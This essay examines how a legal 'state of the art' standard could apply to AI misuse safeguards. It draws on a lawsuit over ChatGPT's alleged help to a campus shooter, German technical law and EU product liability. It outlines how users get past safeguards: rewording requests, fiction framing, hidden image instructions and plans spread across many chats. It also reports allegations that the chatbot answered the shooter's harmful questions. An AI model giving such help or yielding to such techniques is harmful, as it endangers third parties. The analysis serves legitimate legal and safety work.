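# How a legal "state of the art" standard for AI misuse safeguards could be defined and measured

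## AI misuse safeguards and the legal uses of "state of the art"

In law, "state of the art" refers to the level a field has reached at a given time. Some laws require a firm to protect people at that level, and others excuse a maker who had reached it. Courts, regulators and engineers have had to work out what the phrase means in nuclear licensing, product liability, data security and the control of industrial emissions. It now matters for artificial intelligence too, because developers, the companies that train AI models and offer them to others, rely on misuse safeguards. These are measures that stop users from getting harmful help with things like weapons or cyberattacks. Few of the laws define the phrase, and the safeguards change from month to month.

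A lawsuit in Florida shows why the definition matters. On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one of them, sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in May 2026. Joshi's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Phoenix Ikner, the student accused of the shooting, had used ChatGPT for months. It alleges that ChatGPT identified his stepmother's guns from photographs he uploaded and explained how to operate them. ChatGPT also allegedly told him when the student union was busiest and how many victims it usually takes for a shooting to make national news. According to the complaint, Ikner had also written about loneliness, suicide, extremist politics and earlier school shootings, but the system never passed his conversations to a human reviewer.

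OpenAI denies wrongdoing. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that ChatGPT gave factual answers, with information anyone could find in public sources, and did not encourage illegal activity (Martin, 2026, *The widow of a man killed in a Florida mass shooting*). In court, the company has argued that it had no way of knowing about the planned attack and had no legal duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Joshi argues that constitutional free speech protections do not shield the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

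None of these arguments concerns how good the safeguards were. If the case gets past them and OpenAI adds that its safeguards were as good as any available at the time, what would a court have to find out to accept or reject that claim? Other courts may soon face the same question. By September 2026, OpenAI faced more than 50 consumer-harm and wrongful-death suits, including 30 new ones over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*).

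### The layers a request meets

A commercial chatbot has successive layers of safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a plausible set for a hypothetical developer that runs the model on its own servers. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated use.) Someone who downloads a model and runs it at home avoids every layer except the model's own training.

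Account checks take place before a user can make any request. The developer may ask only for an email address, or may require official proof of identity, a practice banks call "know your customer". Strict checks make it harder for a banned user to return under another name, but they reveal little about intent, because a student who signs up as himself passes whatever he plans to do.

Each request then goes through an input classifier, a separate model that screens it, blocks it if it looks harmful and logs the incident. This layer can miss a request that is disguised or one that is innocent on its face. Much of the Florida case consists of the second kind, such as a question about when the student union is busiest.

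Requests that get through reach the main model, which the developer has trained to refuse harmful requests. A user can sometimes get around this refusal training by rewording the question, inventing a respectable purpose or presenting the request as fiction. An output classifier therefore checks the answer before the user sees it. In the design of Clymer and colleagues, the classifier reviews the question and answer together, so it can catch a dangerous reply to a harmless-looking question. It is less effective when an answer contains ordinary facts that become dangerous only when combined with what the user already knows or with answers from earlier conversations.

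Monitoring is supposed to fill that gap by following an account over time. In the same design, repeated suspicious requests lead to a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban, and in egregious cases a human reviews the record and reports the user to the authorities. This kind of monitoring relies on incidents that the classifiers have logged, so it misses a pattern if no single message looked bad enough to log. Joshi's lawyers put most weight on monitoring, arguing that Ikner's messages taken together would have alarmed any thinking human. Askins's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), from a second suit over the same shooting, alleges failures at successive layers: failures to refuse, flag, escalate, restrict, suspend and report.

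Even when monitoring works, someone has to act on what it finds. *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs contend OpenAI could have prevented the shooting by informing the police about the suspect's messages. They allege that the company's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, which OpenAI denies (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian*). If the allegation is true, a better classifier would not have changed the outcome. Bans are limited because they come after the suspicious requests, some of which the model may already have answered, and because a determined user can try to open a new account, so they also depend on identity checks.

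A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request that its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works across most requests of a given type, so a user who has found one doesn't need to search for another for each question. Clymer and colleagues define it more strictly, as an automatic or humanly trivial procedure that turns any question into an input that yields the same answer as unrestricted access. Red-teaming is testing in which skilled people or programs try to defeat the safeguards.

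How a red-team test is run affects what its results mean. If the developer kept banning the testers, they would spend less time looking for jailbreaks and the results would be more erratic. Clymer and colleagues therefore propose leaving the testers' accounts open, telling them when they would have been banned, and adding a time penalty to their score. A separate team measures how hard it is to get past the identity checks, and that result determines the size of the penalty. A single figure for "the safeguards" may thus combine tests of different layers.

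A false refusal occurs when safeguards block a legitimate request, and the false refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests they block. Hunters and new gun owners, for example, ask how a shotgun's safety works. One of the replies that Joshi's lawyers object to included a warning that the wrong ammunition could damage the gun and injure the shooter. Blocking every question about firearms would have stopped Ikner's gun questions, but it would also have withheld that warning from people who need it. Whether safeguards are "as good as any available" therefore depends on how many legitimate requests they block as well as how much misuse they stop.

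### Negligence, defects and the burden of proof

Joshi sues in both negligence and strict liability. In negligence, a firm has to pay for harm only if it fell short of the standard of care, which is the conduct the law demands of a reasonable person or firm. In strict liability, it has to pay even if it took all due care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes American product liability, often called strict, as a mixture of the two that varies considerably from state to state.

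Product liability requires a product and a defect, and the law is unsettled on whether a chatbot is a product. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues thought the most common answer for software was no, unless it was part of a physical object. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reads a later ruling by a federal court in Florida, in a case about the chatbot app Character A.I., as a sign that judges are becoming more willing to say yes. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* is more cautious, saying that the court let the claims of defective design and missing warnings proceed but left open whether the chatbot was a product. The cautious reading is safer, because a court can let a claim proceed without upholding it.

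Joshi's lawyers rely on two tests for a design defect. A design is defective if the product performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use, or if the design's dangers outweigh its benefits. Under the first test, OpenAI's imagined reply that it was as good as the rest may be little help, because consumers may well expect that no chatbot will help plan a shooting, even if every chatbot on the market would have done so. The best available alternative matters much more under the second test, because a court weighing risks against benefits will want to know how much a safer design would have cost and how many false refusals it would have caused. Many American states go further and expect the claimant to show a reasonable alternative design, meaning a feasible, safer design that the maker could have used.

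The claimant normally bears the burden of proof. Joshi must show both that OpenAI was careless or its product defective and that this caused her husband's death. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect causation to be difficult to prove in AI cases because a victim may never learn that an AI system was involved. That obstacle is smaller here because Florida's police obtained Ikner's chat logs. But OpenAI's remark about public sources is also relevant to causation, because if a search engine would have given the same facts, the company can argue that the shooting would have happened anyway.

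A true defence shifts the burden of proof to the defendant. Joshi expects one such defence, immunity under the federal law that protects online services from liability for what others publish through them. Who bears the burden matters a good deal for "state of the art" because the best evidence about a developer's safeguards is in the developer's own files. A claimant who has to prove that better safeguards existed must first obtain that evidence or find an expert who can do without it.

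### A defence, a duty and a piece of evidence

Lawyers use "state of the art" for three jobs, and people who argue about the phrase often have different ones in mind.

As a defence, "state of the art" means that no one could have known of the defect. In European product liability law, the scientific-knowledge defence (also called the development risks defence) excuses a producer if the most advanced accessible knowledge could not have revealed it. Applied to the Florida case, the test would be whether anyone could have discovered, when OpenAI supplied that version of ChatGPT, that a user could collect help for an attack through months of scattered questions. How OpenAI compared with its competitors would not matter. OpenAI has argued that it could not have known what this shooter planned, but that would not matter either, because ignorance of one user's plan differs from ignorance of a weakness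 in the product. The defence would also fail if OpenAI knew of the weakness but not how to fix it. Joshi's lawyers quote Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that strong scientific knowledge for fixing such models does not yet exist. That may be a good reason to think a safer design was out of reach, but it does not suggest that the danger was undiscoverable.

Used as a duty, as in the EU's code of practice for advanced AI models, "state of the art" means that a firm must reach a certain level. OpenAI would comply if its safeguards met that level on the relevant day, regardless of the shooting. A regulator could find a breach even if nobody had been harmed, and a user could commit murder with the help of a model whose developer had met the level. Being as good as any competitor is enough only if the law requires no more than the best that competitors do. Joshi has no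 state-of-the-art rule to cite in her complaint, and relies instead on the general duty of reasonable care and on the argument that OpenAI took on a special duty when it adopted a mission to benefit "all of humanity".

As evidence, the state of the art shows what was feasible. It doesn't settle a case alone, but it helps a judge or jury decide whether the firm took reasonable care or whether a safer design was feasible. Either side can use it. Joshi's lawyers allege that fourteen measures were feasible when OpenAI designed the product, including jailbreak detection, classifiers that recognise intent, a memory that tracks warning signs across conversations, and human review of ambiguous cases. OpenAI could answer with evidence that no developer had made such a memory work without flagging many harmless users.

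The list is weaker evidence than its length suggests. It includes training on human feedback, which OpenAI has used for ChatGPT from the start, and red-teaming, which is common among developers. The lawyers partly concede this when they ask for "meaningful" red-teaming. The actual dispute is about how well OpenAI carried out familiar measures, and a list of those measures cannot settle it.

### What a usable standard has to fix

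In any of its legal uses, "state of the art" can be applied to a set of safeguards only once it is settled what level of protection the phrase means, what date it refers to, how the safeguards are measured, and who judges them.

A "state of the art" standard may set the required level of safeguards at industry custom, meaning what firms ordinarily do; at best practice, meaning what firms accept as the best way to handle a risk; or at the most that anyone has shown to be technically possible. These levels can differ widely. If OpenAI and most other developers judged each message separately, and a single research group had shown how to detect a plan across months of chat, OpenAI would meet a standard based on custom but fail one based on what has been shown to be possible.

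The date for judging the state of the art is hard to choose because an AI service, unlike a car, keeps changing after its release. According to Joshi's *Complaint*, in the seven weeks before the shooting OpenAI launched a preview of GPT-4.5, released GPT-4.1 and, the day before the attack, published its safety report on the models o3 and o4-mini. In the design of Clymer and colleagues, the developer retrains the assistant and the classifiers every 24 hours to fix newly found vulnerabilities. A court could use the date of the model's release, its last update or the conversation at issue. Joshi's lawyers plead that the defects were present when ChatGPT left OpenAI's hands, and also that OpenAI retains control of it while people use it. Both descriptions are plausible for an online service, but they support different dates.

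The measure determines what "as good as" means. Possible measures include the share of harmful requests that get an answer, the hours a red team needs to find a universal jailbreak, and the false refusal rate. A developer might lead on one and trail on another. The unit tested, such as a single request or a series of conversations, matters as much as the score. Safeguards that score perfectly on single requests may be useless against a harmful plan spread over hundreds of conversations, which is what Joshi alleges. OpenAI would do well on a test that used only single requests, but that test would not address her complaint.

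Someone also has to judge whether a developer met the standard. In an American negligence case that reaches trial, the jury decides whether the developer took adequate care, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect the states to differ over whether such cases should go to trial. They also point out that parties settle the vast majority of viable claims, and that years or even decades can pass between a claim and a final judgment. By then the safeguards at issue will be obsolete. A regulator, or an external evaluator with no financial or managerial dependence on the developer, could reach a judgment sooner, but only with enough time and access. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported that it had less time to test o3 and o4-mini than it had for earlier models and could not see their internal reasoning, and that such limits kept it from robustly assessing the models' capabilities. Certifying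 safeguards would require at least as much access as testing capabilities, including to the classifiers and the records of account bans, which outsiders normally cannot inspect.

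## The German three-level test and its scoring method for IT security

German lawyers have argued about how demanding a standard "state of the art" is since the 1970s, when the country was deciding whether to build a new kind of nuclear reactor. That dispute produced a three-level test, which an industry association now uses to score about thirty technical measures in IT security, from disk encryption to web firewalls.

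### The Kalkar decision

A farmer challenged the construction permit for a nearby reactor at Kalkar, a fast breeder designed to produce more nuclear fuel than it consumes. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the authorities could license a plant only if the applicant had taken the precautions against damage required by the "state of science and technology". The administrative court doubted that parliament could leave so much to such a vague phrase. It asked the Federal Constitutional Court to decide whether a statute could permit such a dangerous technology without itself specifying how safe a reactor must be.

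On 8 August 1978 the Court held that it could, mainly because knowledge of reactor safety would keep growing. If parliament had written fixed requirements into the act, operators could have gone on meeting them long after engineers had learned to do better. An open term lets the required protection rise with the knowledge. The Court also declined to demand absolute safety, because nobody can rule out every harm, and it accepted that citizens must live with some remaining risk. Because the term is open, licensing authorities and courts must work out what it means in each case.

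Legislators have since used the same reasoning in many other fields. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) explains in *Implementing the “state of the art”* that technology develops faster than legislation, so laws refer to the state of the art instead of listing technical requirements.

### What a judge has to find out at each level

The Court distinguished the phrase in the Atomic Energy Act from two less demanding ones, and the three together form the test.

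The least demanding level is the "generally accepted rules of technology". A technique belongs here if most experts accept it and it has proven itself in practice, even if better techniques exist. The judge has to establish the prevailing opinion among practitioners, but doesn't have to decide whether it is right. Published standards make this easier. Schmitz, in *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of ‘State of the Art’*, notes that German law presumes a technical standard, such as a DIN norm, to reflect the generally accepted rules until someone proves otherwise.

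Even this level requires more than industry custom. The term "generally accepted rule" comes from building law. According to the Bayerische Architektenkammer, the Bavarian chamber of architects, science must recognise such a rule as theoretically correct, and the rule must have established itself in practice. If every builder in a town left out the damp-proofing, that custom would not be a generally accepted rule because it would fail the first condition.

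"State of the art" is the next level up, nearer the front of technical development. A technique can reach it before most practitioners have accepted it, so a judge can't settle the matter by finding out what the majority thinks. Where experts disagree, the court has to decide for itself which technique is more effective and whether it is ready for use. German emissions law defines the level by advanced processes that show a measure to be suitable in practice. Liebert (2019), in *Technische Normen im deutschen Recht*, reads this as requiring that trials have already shown that suitability, so a promising laboratory result is not enough.

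The level is also relative. According to the University of Wuppertal's *Stand der Technik und Verhältnismäßigkeit*, it is set by comparing solutions that firms already operate, and it does not guarantee a fixed amount of protection. If every AI developer's safeguards are easy to defeat, the best of them may be state of the art and still give little protection.

The most demanding level is the "state of science and technology", which the Atomic Energy Act uses. It requires the precautions that are necessary according to the latest scientific knowledge, whether or not anyone can yet build them. If nobody can, the authority has to refuse the licence. In nuclear licensing, the authority weighs the scientists' views, and judges have a smaller role. A brief against the Biblis nuclear plant, published by the doctors' group IPPNW, cites a 1985 ruling in which the Federal Administrative Court, referring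 to Kalkar, held that judges may not replace the executive's assessment of scientific disputes and risks with their own.

That division of labour depends on there being a licence. In a suit like Joshi's against OpenAI, no authority has assessed the safeguards beforehand, so a court would have to assess the science itself.

The choice of level can determine whether a developer must use a safeguard. In the imagined case above, only a research group can detect a plan spread across months of chat. A law set at the generally accepted rules would not require developers to use the group's method. A law set at the state of the art would not require it until someone had shown that it worked in practice. If the science showed the method to be necessary, a law set at the state of science and technology would require a developer to build it or keep the chatbot off the market.

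A legislature choosing among the levels can follow the usual principle in technical safety law, which is that the law demands more effort to prevent damage when the interest at stake is more important and the possible damage is greater (Marburger 1981). This principle helps explain why nuclear law uses the highest level. It would also support a stricter level for safeguards against help with biological weapons than for safeguards against help with petty fraud, even in the same chatbot.

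### From reactors to critical infrastructure

The middle level became important for computer security in July 2015, when Germany's IT Security Act came into force. The act obliged operators of critical infrastructure, in sectors such as energy, water, health and finance, to prevent disruptions to the availability, integrity, confidentiality and authenticity of the IT systems that their services depend on. Their safeguards had to follow the state of the art, and they had to prove to the BSI that they did. The act did not define the state of the art, but operators did not have to take measures whose cost was out of proportion to the consequences of a failure.

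For Schmitz, whether a measure is state of the art is an objective question, and the answer does not depend on the operator's wealth. Cost is considered afterwards, in deciding how much of that level a particular operator must provide. This separation is useful for AI because a small developer could argue that it cannot afford the best classifier without also arguing that no better classifier exists. However, Kumari, Schiffner and Schmitz (2022) point out in *SMART* that German waste law makes weighing expense against benefit part of determining the state of the art itself.

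To fill the gap in the IT Security Act, the legislature let operators or their associations write a security standard for their sector and submit it to the BSI, which decided whether it was suitable. In draft guidance, the BSI asked them to define the standard's scope and aims, assess the threats to the sector, analyse the risks and derive suitable measures. The water industry got the first approval, on 1 August 2017, for an information sheet and a security manual, with yearly updates.

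TeleTrusT (2023), the German IT security association, objected that it was unclear how the water industry had chosen its measures and what criteria the BSI had used to accept them as state of the art. Schmitz adds that industry associations have an interest in getting approval for what they already regard as best practice, which may fall short of the state of the art. Without published criteria, an outsider cannot tell whether the BSI held the industry's proposal to the legal standard.

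The BSI's advice makes the second outcome more likely. It suggests determining the state of the art from existing standards, such as DIN or ISO, or from examples proven in practice. Yet under the three-level test, a DIN standard is presumed to show only the generally accepted rules. Committees take time to agree on a standard, and better techniques may have emerged by the time they do.

The BSI has since taken on more of the work itself. On 1 January 2026 it released a new catalogue of baseline protection. heise online's *BSI publishes first guide for IT Basic Protection++* reports that this fulfils a legal duty to define a new state of the art, binding on all organisations that Germany's new cybersecurity rules class as important. The old version remains valid until the end of 2028, which allows about three years for the changeover. The first guide to the new version is for pilot projects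 only.

Schmitz argues that the three-level test can also serve at EU level, where laws on network security and data protection refer to the state of the art without a binding definition. Schmitz reasons that the test does not depend on any feature of reactors. It places the state of the art between established practice and the newest research, which is possible for any technology, and it allows techniques to move between levels. This is a good reason to think the test could also work for AI safeguards, although Schmitz cites no EU court that has adopted it. But the test only ranks the levels and gives no way to tell which one a particular encryption method or classifier has reached.

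### How TeleTrusT scores a measure

TeleTrusT has tried to supply that missing step. It set up a task force in 2015 and published the first edition of its guideline on the state of the art in IT security in 2016. The guideline is not law, but Clyde & Co's *Recalibrating IT security* (2025) says that authorities and courts will most likely rely on it when they judge a company's security measures, and that auditors and purchasers already refer to it.

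TeleTrusT defines the state of the art as the best-performing security measure on the market for achieving the law's aim. To decide whether a measure qualifies, the task force rates how far experts recognise it and how far it has proved itself in practice. Each of these two dimensions has a set of deliberately simple questions, each with three possible answers that correspond to the three levels. The assessor must justify every answer. No single answer decides the level, because each question covers only part of the matter.

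The answers earn points, and the average for each dimension determines the measure's position on a chart. The horizontal axis shows proof in practice, and the vertical axis shows recognition by experts. Measures still in research lie to the left of a line that marks market entry. They can lie at any height, because experts may already think highly of a measure that is not yet on the market. State-of-the-art measures lie to the right of that line. The generally accepted rules occupy the upper right corner, where measures are both widely recognised and well tried. Measures that experts hardly recognise or no longer recognise lie at the bottom.

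Averaging the answers can hide differences between measures. Suppose the three answers were worth one, two and three points, and a dimension had four questions. A measure with four middle answers would average two points. So would a measure with two of the lowest answers and two of the highest, such as a product that thousands of firms had bought but only in the past month. A reader could see the difference in the written justifications but not in the position on the chart.

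Security experts then rate the entry anonymously on an online platform, and the task force's panel discusses the results and agrees on a decision. Besides the answers on the form, the panel considers whether the text is technically correct and up to date. If it rejects an entry, it gives the author reasons, and the author can revise and resubmit it. TeleTrusT aims to publish a new edition every two years, with smaller revisions in between. The thoroughly revised 2025 edition still classifies each measure by recognition and proof in practice, a feature that CyberCompare, a member firm, calls unique.

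The chart is based on an account of how security measures age. A measure begins in research, becomes state of the art when it reaches the market, and joins the generally accepted rules as it spreads and standards bodies describe it. TeleTrusT's *Handreichung Stand der Technik* (2018) describes only these three stages. Later editions add a fourth, in which a measure loses its recognition and companies should no longer use it, for example because attackers have broken it or the manufacturer has stopped supporting it. This stage was needed because even a widely used and well-known measure is no longer effective once attackers have learned to defeat it. An AI classifier could reach this stage within hours if someone published a universal jailbreak for it, and leave it again after retraining.

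TeleTrusT therefore does not accept a single assessment followed by routine software patches as proof that a company has kept up with the state of the art. The company must regularly compare its measures with the alternatives on the market, using a transparent method. A similar duty would suit AI developers, but a two-year publishing cycle would be too slow. If developers retrain their classifiers daily, as in Clymer and colleagues' design, a list of approved classifiers will be out of date long before the next edition.

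### Multi-factor authentication

The guideline's entry on multi-factor authentication is an example of the method's output. The measure requires users to prove their identity in more than one way, usually with two of these: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a security token; and a physical feature, such as a fingerprint. TeleTrusT lists the threats it addresses, chiefly the theft and misuse of identities, and cites a 2017 Verizon figure that weak or stolen passwords cause 81% of data breaches. TeleTrusT advises against combining two methods of the same kind, such as a password and a PIN.

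UNINET, an Austrian consultancy that belongs to the task force, presented the resulting classification in April 2025. Its *TeleTrusT Handreichung Stand der Technik zur Umsetzung zukunftsfähiger Sicherheitskonzepte* (2025) rates multi-factor authentication as state of the art. It rates post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers, as "not yet" state of the art, but labels this example as constructed.

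The result for multi-factor authentication is plausible, but one could argue that the measure is already a generally accepted rule. TeleTrusT itself says that many applications include it and that financial regulators and other authorities require it for access to sensitive systems. TeleTrusT also admits that the border between generally accepted rules and the state of the art is hard to draw, while the step from research to the state of the art is easy to spot because a product goes on sale. The uncertainty may not matter much for a company that lacks multi-factor authentication, since it falls short under either classification. It would matter for a company that has the measure and wants to know whether it must adopt something better.

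The entry also covers very different products under one name. TeleTrusT says that the possible methods are not necessarily equivalent, even in combination, and that any combination is better than a password alone. A company with a poor combination and a company with an excellent one could therefore both claim to use a state-of-the-art measure. Similarly, if a panel approved "output classifiers" as a category, OpenAI and a much more careful competitor could both meet the standard.

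### Recognition instead of performance

TeleTrusT defines the state of the art by performance but scores measures on their reputation and use. The guideline explicitly assumes that each measure is suitable for its purpose and does not check this in individual cases, because it describes types of technology rather than particular products. This is reasonable where someone else tests the products, and TeleTrusT recommends that independent auditors verify how a company has implemented its security functions. For AI safeguards, the same approach would leave out the main point in dispute, which is how well they work. Experts could agree that output classifiers are well recognised and widely used without knowing whether a given one stops half of all harmful answers or nearly all of them.

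Using market entry as the dividing line creates a problem that Kumari and colleagues also find in technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale that NASA developed to judge whether a technology is ready for use. The scale shows whether a product can go into production but not how good it is. They argue that this omission is worse for software, because a program can be in many more states than a machine and there are more ways to build the same function, which makes the quality of competing solutions hard to compare. They warn that the mismatch could leave systems less protected than they could be, and propose assessing quality and readiness together.

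A vendor can also put a product on sale before anyone has shown that it works. In the TeleTrusT life cycle, that launch moves the measure from research into the state of the art. Yet the guideline's general criteria for products include successful testing in practice, as does the reading of German emissions law that Liebert gives. This stricter criterion is better for a legal duty, because without it a company could cite a newly launched product as proof that it had met the standard, or a claimant could fault a company for not having bought it.

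Market entry is also a poor criterion for AI developers because many of their safeguards are never sold. A developer may build a classifier for its own chatbot and keep it secret. Schmitz takes "available" to mean generally available on the market, and suggests that a tool may fail that test if its only vendor offers it to competitors on abusive terms. By that reasoning, a classifier that a developer refuses to share would not count as available, and its competitors would have no duty to match it. A better test for AI would be whether a safeguard has worked in a running service, with a separate assessment of how much a competitor could have known about it or reproduced.

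TeleTrusT scores only technical measures. Its guideline also covers organisational measures, but TeleTrusT treats these mainly as a matter of written standards and established good practice that rarely needs updating. A similar scoring method would therefore not cover the alleged decision not to alert the police in the Tumbler Ridge case.

Finally, security vendors are represented on the panel, and a vendor gains when the law comes to expect customers to have a measure it sells. The contributors to the 2023 edition came mostly from security vendors, consultancies, testing companies and law firms. One was from a university of applied sciences, and none was from a hospital, a power company or a waterworks. Two worked for CrowdStrike, which sells software for detecting attacks on computers and other devices, and the guideline has an entry on that kind of software. This does not show that anyone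 skewed a score. Vendors' engineers know the technology well, and anonymous rating and written reasons make it harder to get a weak measure accepted. CyberCompare, which praises the guideline, finds it useful for justifying security budgets and notes that some of its recommendations go far beyond what cyber insurers commonly require.

The water industry had the opposite incentive when it wrote its own standard, because its members would have to pay for whatever it required. AI developers are mostly in the same position. They build their own safeguards, pay for the computing and lose customers when a classifier blocks legitimate requests. A panel of developers would therefore have reason to set the level low, while a panel of companies that sell safeguards to developers would have reason to set it high.

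## The scientific-knowledge defence in European product liability

While a panel like TeleTrusT's decides which safeguards a firm ought to have, the scientific-knowledge defence in European product liability law concerns what anyone could have known about the danger. The Product Liability Directive of 1985 makes producers strictly liable for defective products, but Article 7(e) lets a producer escape liability by proving that "the state of scientific and technical knowledge" when it put the product into circulation did not "enable the existence of the defect to be discovered".

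The clause was a compromise. The European Commission first proposed making producers liable even for defects that nobody could have known about. The Economic and Social Committee, a European advisory body, warned in 1979 that insuring such risks would probably be expensive and could hold back innovation. The final text included the defence but allowed each member state to deny it to producers (European Commission, 2000). A Fondazione Rosselli study for the Commission found that the clause was still used rather little in Europe, so its meaning depends on a few court judgments.

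### The case against the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom implemented the Directive through the Consumer Protection Act 1987 but changed the wording of the defence. Under the Act, the test was whether a producer "of products of the same description" might be expected to have discovered the defect. The Commission objected that this turned strict liability back into negligence. In its view, Article 7(e) required a producer to show that no one could have found the defect, while under the British wording it might be enough to show that similar producers taking the usual precautions would have missed it. The Commission had raised six complaints about the Act in 1989 but took only this one to court.

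In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice held that the most advanced knowledge counts, whatever the practices and safety standards of the producer's industry. The test is objective, so a court presumes that the producer was informed of that knowledge, regardless of what the producer actually knew. But the knowledge must have been accessible when the product went into circulation. The court acknowledged that this condition would be difficult to interpret and left national courts to resolve the difficulty.

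Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the Court, had said that a producer cannot defend itself by showing that none of its competitors takes the measures needed to remove a defect. He also thought that a single isolated scientific opinion pointing to the danger could defeat the defence, even if every other expert disagreed, because the risk would no longer be unforeseeable.

The United Kingdom still won the case. The Commission had to prove that the Act would clearly fail to achieve the Directive's result, but it had relied on a few words taken out of context. The Act put the burden of proof on the producer, as the Directive requires, and did not limit which knowledge counted. It also required courts to interpret it in line with the Directive, and the Commission could cite no British judgment that had done otherwise. The wording stayed in force on the understanding that British courts would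 give it the same meaning as Article 7(e).

Under that reading, OpenAI could not defend itself with the hypothetical claim that its safeguards were as good as any available, and the defence would require a standard close to the most demanding of the three German levels.

### Infected blood

Britain's High Court of Justice soon had to apply that reading in *A and Others v The National Blood Authority and Others* (2001), in which 114 people sought compensation for hepatitis C they had caught from blood or blood products since March 1988. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but they told patients only if asked, and patients very rarely asked.

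The National Blood Authority accepted that it had known of the risk, but argued that Article 7(e) still protected it unless accessible knowledge would have let it find the virus in the particular bag that a patient received. Finding the virus in a given bag was difficult or impossible for much of the period. Japan introduced a screening test at the end of 1989, but Britain did not begin routine screening until September 1991. The first version of the test caught about 90% of donations infected with the most common British strain, but only about 30% of those infected with other strains. The claimants replied that the defence covers only unknown risks, and that anyone who supplies blood once it is known that blood can carry the virus does so at their own risk.

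Mr Justice Burton agreed with the claimants. He reasoned that Article 7(e) exists to protect innovators from unknown risks, and that the Authority's reading would have extended that protection to known ones. A producer who knows of a risk can insure against it, even if, like the Authority, it must keep supplying the product. For the purposes of the defence, the defect was the presence of hepatitis in some blood, and it did not matter that nobody could tell which bags were infected.

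Courts elsewhere had divided on the point. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had refused the defence to a mineral water producer whose bottle exploded because of an undiscoverable crack. People had long known that refillable bottles of fizzy drink could burst. But an Amsterdam court had accepted the defence from a blood supplier because no practicable test could detect HIV soon after infection, and Australian judges, applying a similar statute, had dismissed a claim over oysters that carried hepatitis A. Burton doubted that the lawyers in the Dutch and Australian cases had argued the point, and he noted that the Australian wording was more favourable to producers. He also disagreed with Jane Stapleton, a scholar of product liability, who had written that the defence seems to cover some well-known risks, such as hepatitis in donated blood. The government did not appeal, according to Hansard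 (2001), so no higher court reviewed his answer.

A producer can still avoid liability for a known risk if the product is not defective. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and people may knowingly accept a danger, as they do with alcohol. The public had not accepted the risk of infected blood, because nobody had told them about it. Burton refused to consider what the Authority could have done differently, or at what cost, but he said courts could compare a product with similar ones on the market. OpenAI's claim to be as good as any available might therefore help show how much safety people are entitled to expect from a chatbot.

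### Is the next jailbreak a known risk?

Developers know that jailbreaks exist but not which one users will find next. Suppose a user finds a new universal jailbreak, gets a chatbot's help building a weapon and injures a bystander, who sues the developer.

The bystander's lawyers would argue that this is the blood case again. Developers hire red teams because they expect people to defeat their safeguards, and daily retraining, as in Clymer and colleagues' design, would be pointless unless the developer expected new vulnerabilities. The developer cannot identify the next successful input in advance, just as the Authority could not identify the infected bag. The bystander's case is stronger in one respect, because any given bag was probably clean, whereas everyone who uses a chatbot uses the same model. The weakness is therefore certainly present, and only the way to exploit it is unknown.

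The developer would answer that "jailbreak" is too general a description to count as a defect. Hepatitis C is one virus that does harm in one way, whereas two jailbreaks may have nothing in common except that they work, and knowing about the first may not help anyone find the second. If knowing that software contains errors were enough to make each error a known risk, no software company could ever use the defence, and the EU would hardly have kept it in a new directive that expressly covers software. The developer could add that the blood case concerned a few bad items among many good ones, and that Burton expected a flaw in the design of a whole product line to raise harder problems.

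The bystander has the better argument in most cases. The injury resulted from the danger that a determined user could get help with a weapon. Developers test for this danger, and it is much more specific than the danger that software contains errors. If the new jailbreak rewords a request or presents it as fiction, it uses a well-known method. The developer cannot rely on the fact that nobody knew how to close the gap, because Burton held that the defence does not cover a known risk, even an unavoidable one.

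The defence would still be useful when a danger really was new. If nobody had suspected that a user could get past a model's safeguards by hiding instructions in a picture, the first developer attacked this way could plausibly say that the defect was undiscoverable. Burton said that even an occasional faulty item may qualify for the defence once, before the problem is known. After the attack was first published, later victims could treat it as a known risk.

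A court would therefore have to decide whether a jailbreak belonged to a known family of attacks or started a new one. Experts could disagree, because almost any attack fits a known family if the family is described broadly enough. Hogan Lovells' *The development risks defence* warns that it can be very difficult to capture the state of knowledge at the time a product went into circulation. A dated public register of attack methods would make this easier if its entries were specific enough to show what a developer could have learned from them. The legal question would still be open, because Burton's judgment does not bind courts in the EU, which could follow the Amsterdam ruling instead.

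### Findings that stay inside a laboratory

The answer also depends on who had found the jailbreak. If a rival developer discovered it a year earlier and told no one, that knowledge may not have been accessible.

Tesauro illustrated accessibility with the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes a discovery in Chinese in a local journal that does not circulate outside the region. He thought it unreasonable to hold a European producer liable for missing it. The relevant knowledge is what circulates in the scientific community as a whole, given the real opportunities for information to spread. Burton found the example unhelpful because Manchuria might be the very place to look if the region were renowned for the product. He suggested unpublished research kept inside a company's own laboratory as a better example.

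Under that suggestion, the rival's secret finding would be inaccessible, and the developer could still use the defence. It is only a suggestion, because the issue did not arise in the blood case, but it fits the Court of Justice's reasoning. A court cannot sensibly presume that a producer knew what its competitor was hiding. Burton's words, taken literally, might also cover a finding in the developer's own files, but a developer whose own red team had found the jailbreak could hardly prove that the state of knowledge did not allow anyone to discover it.

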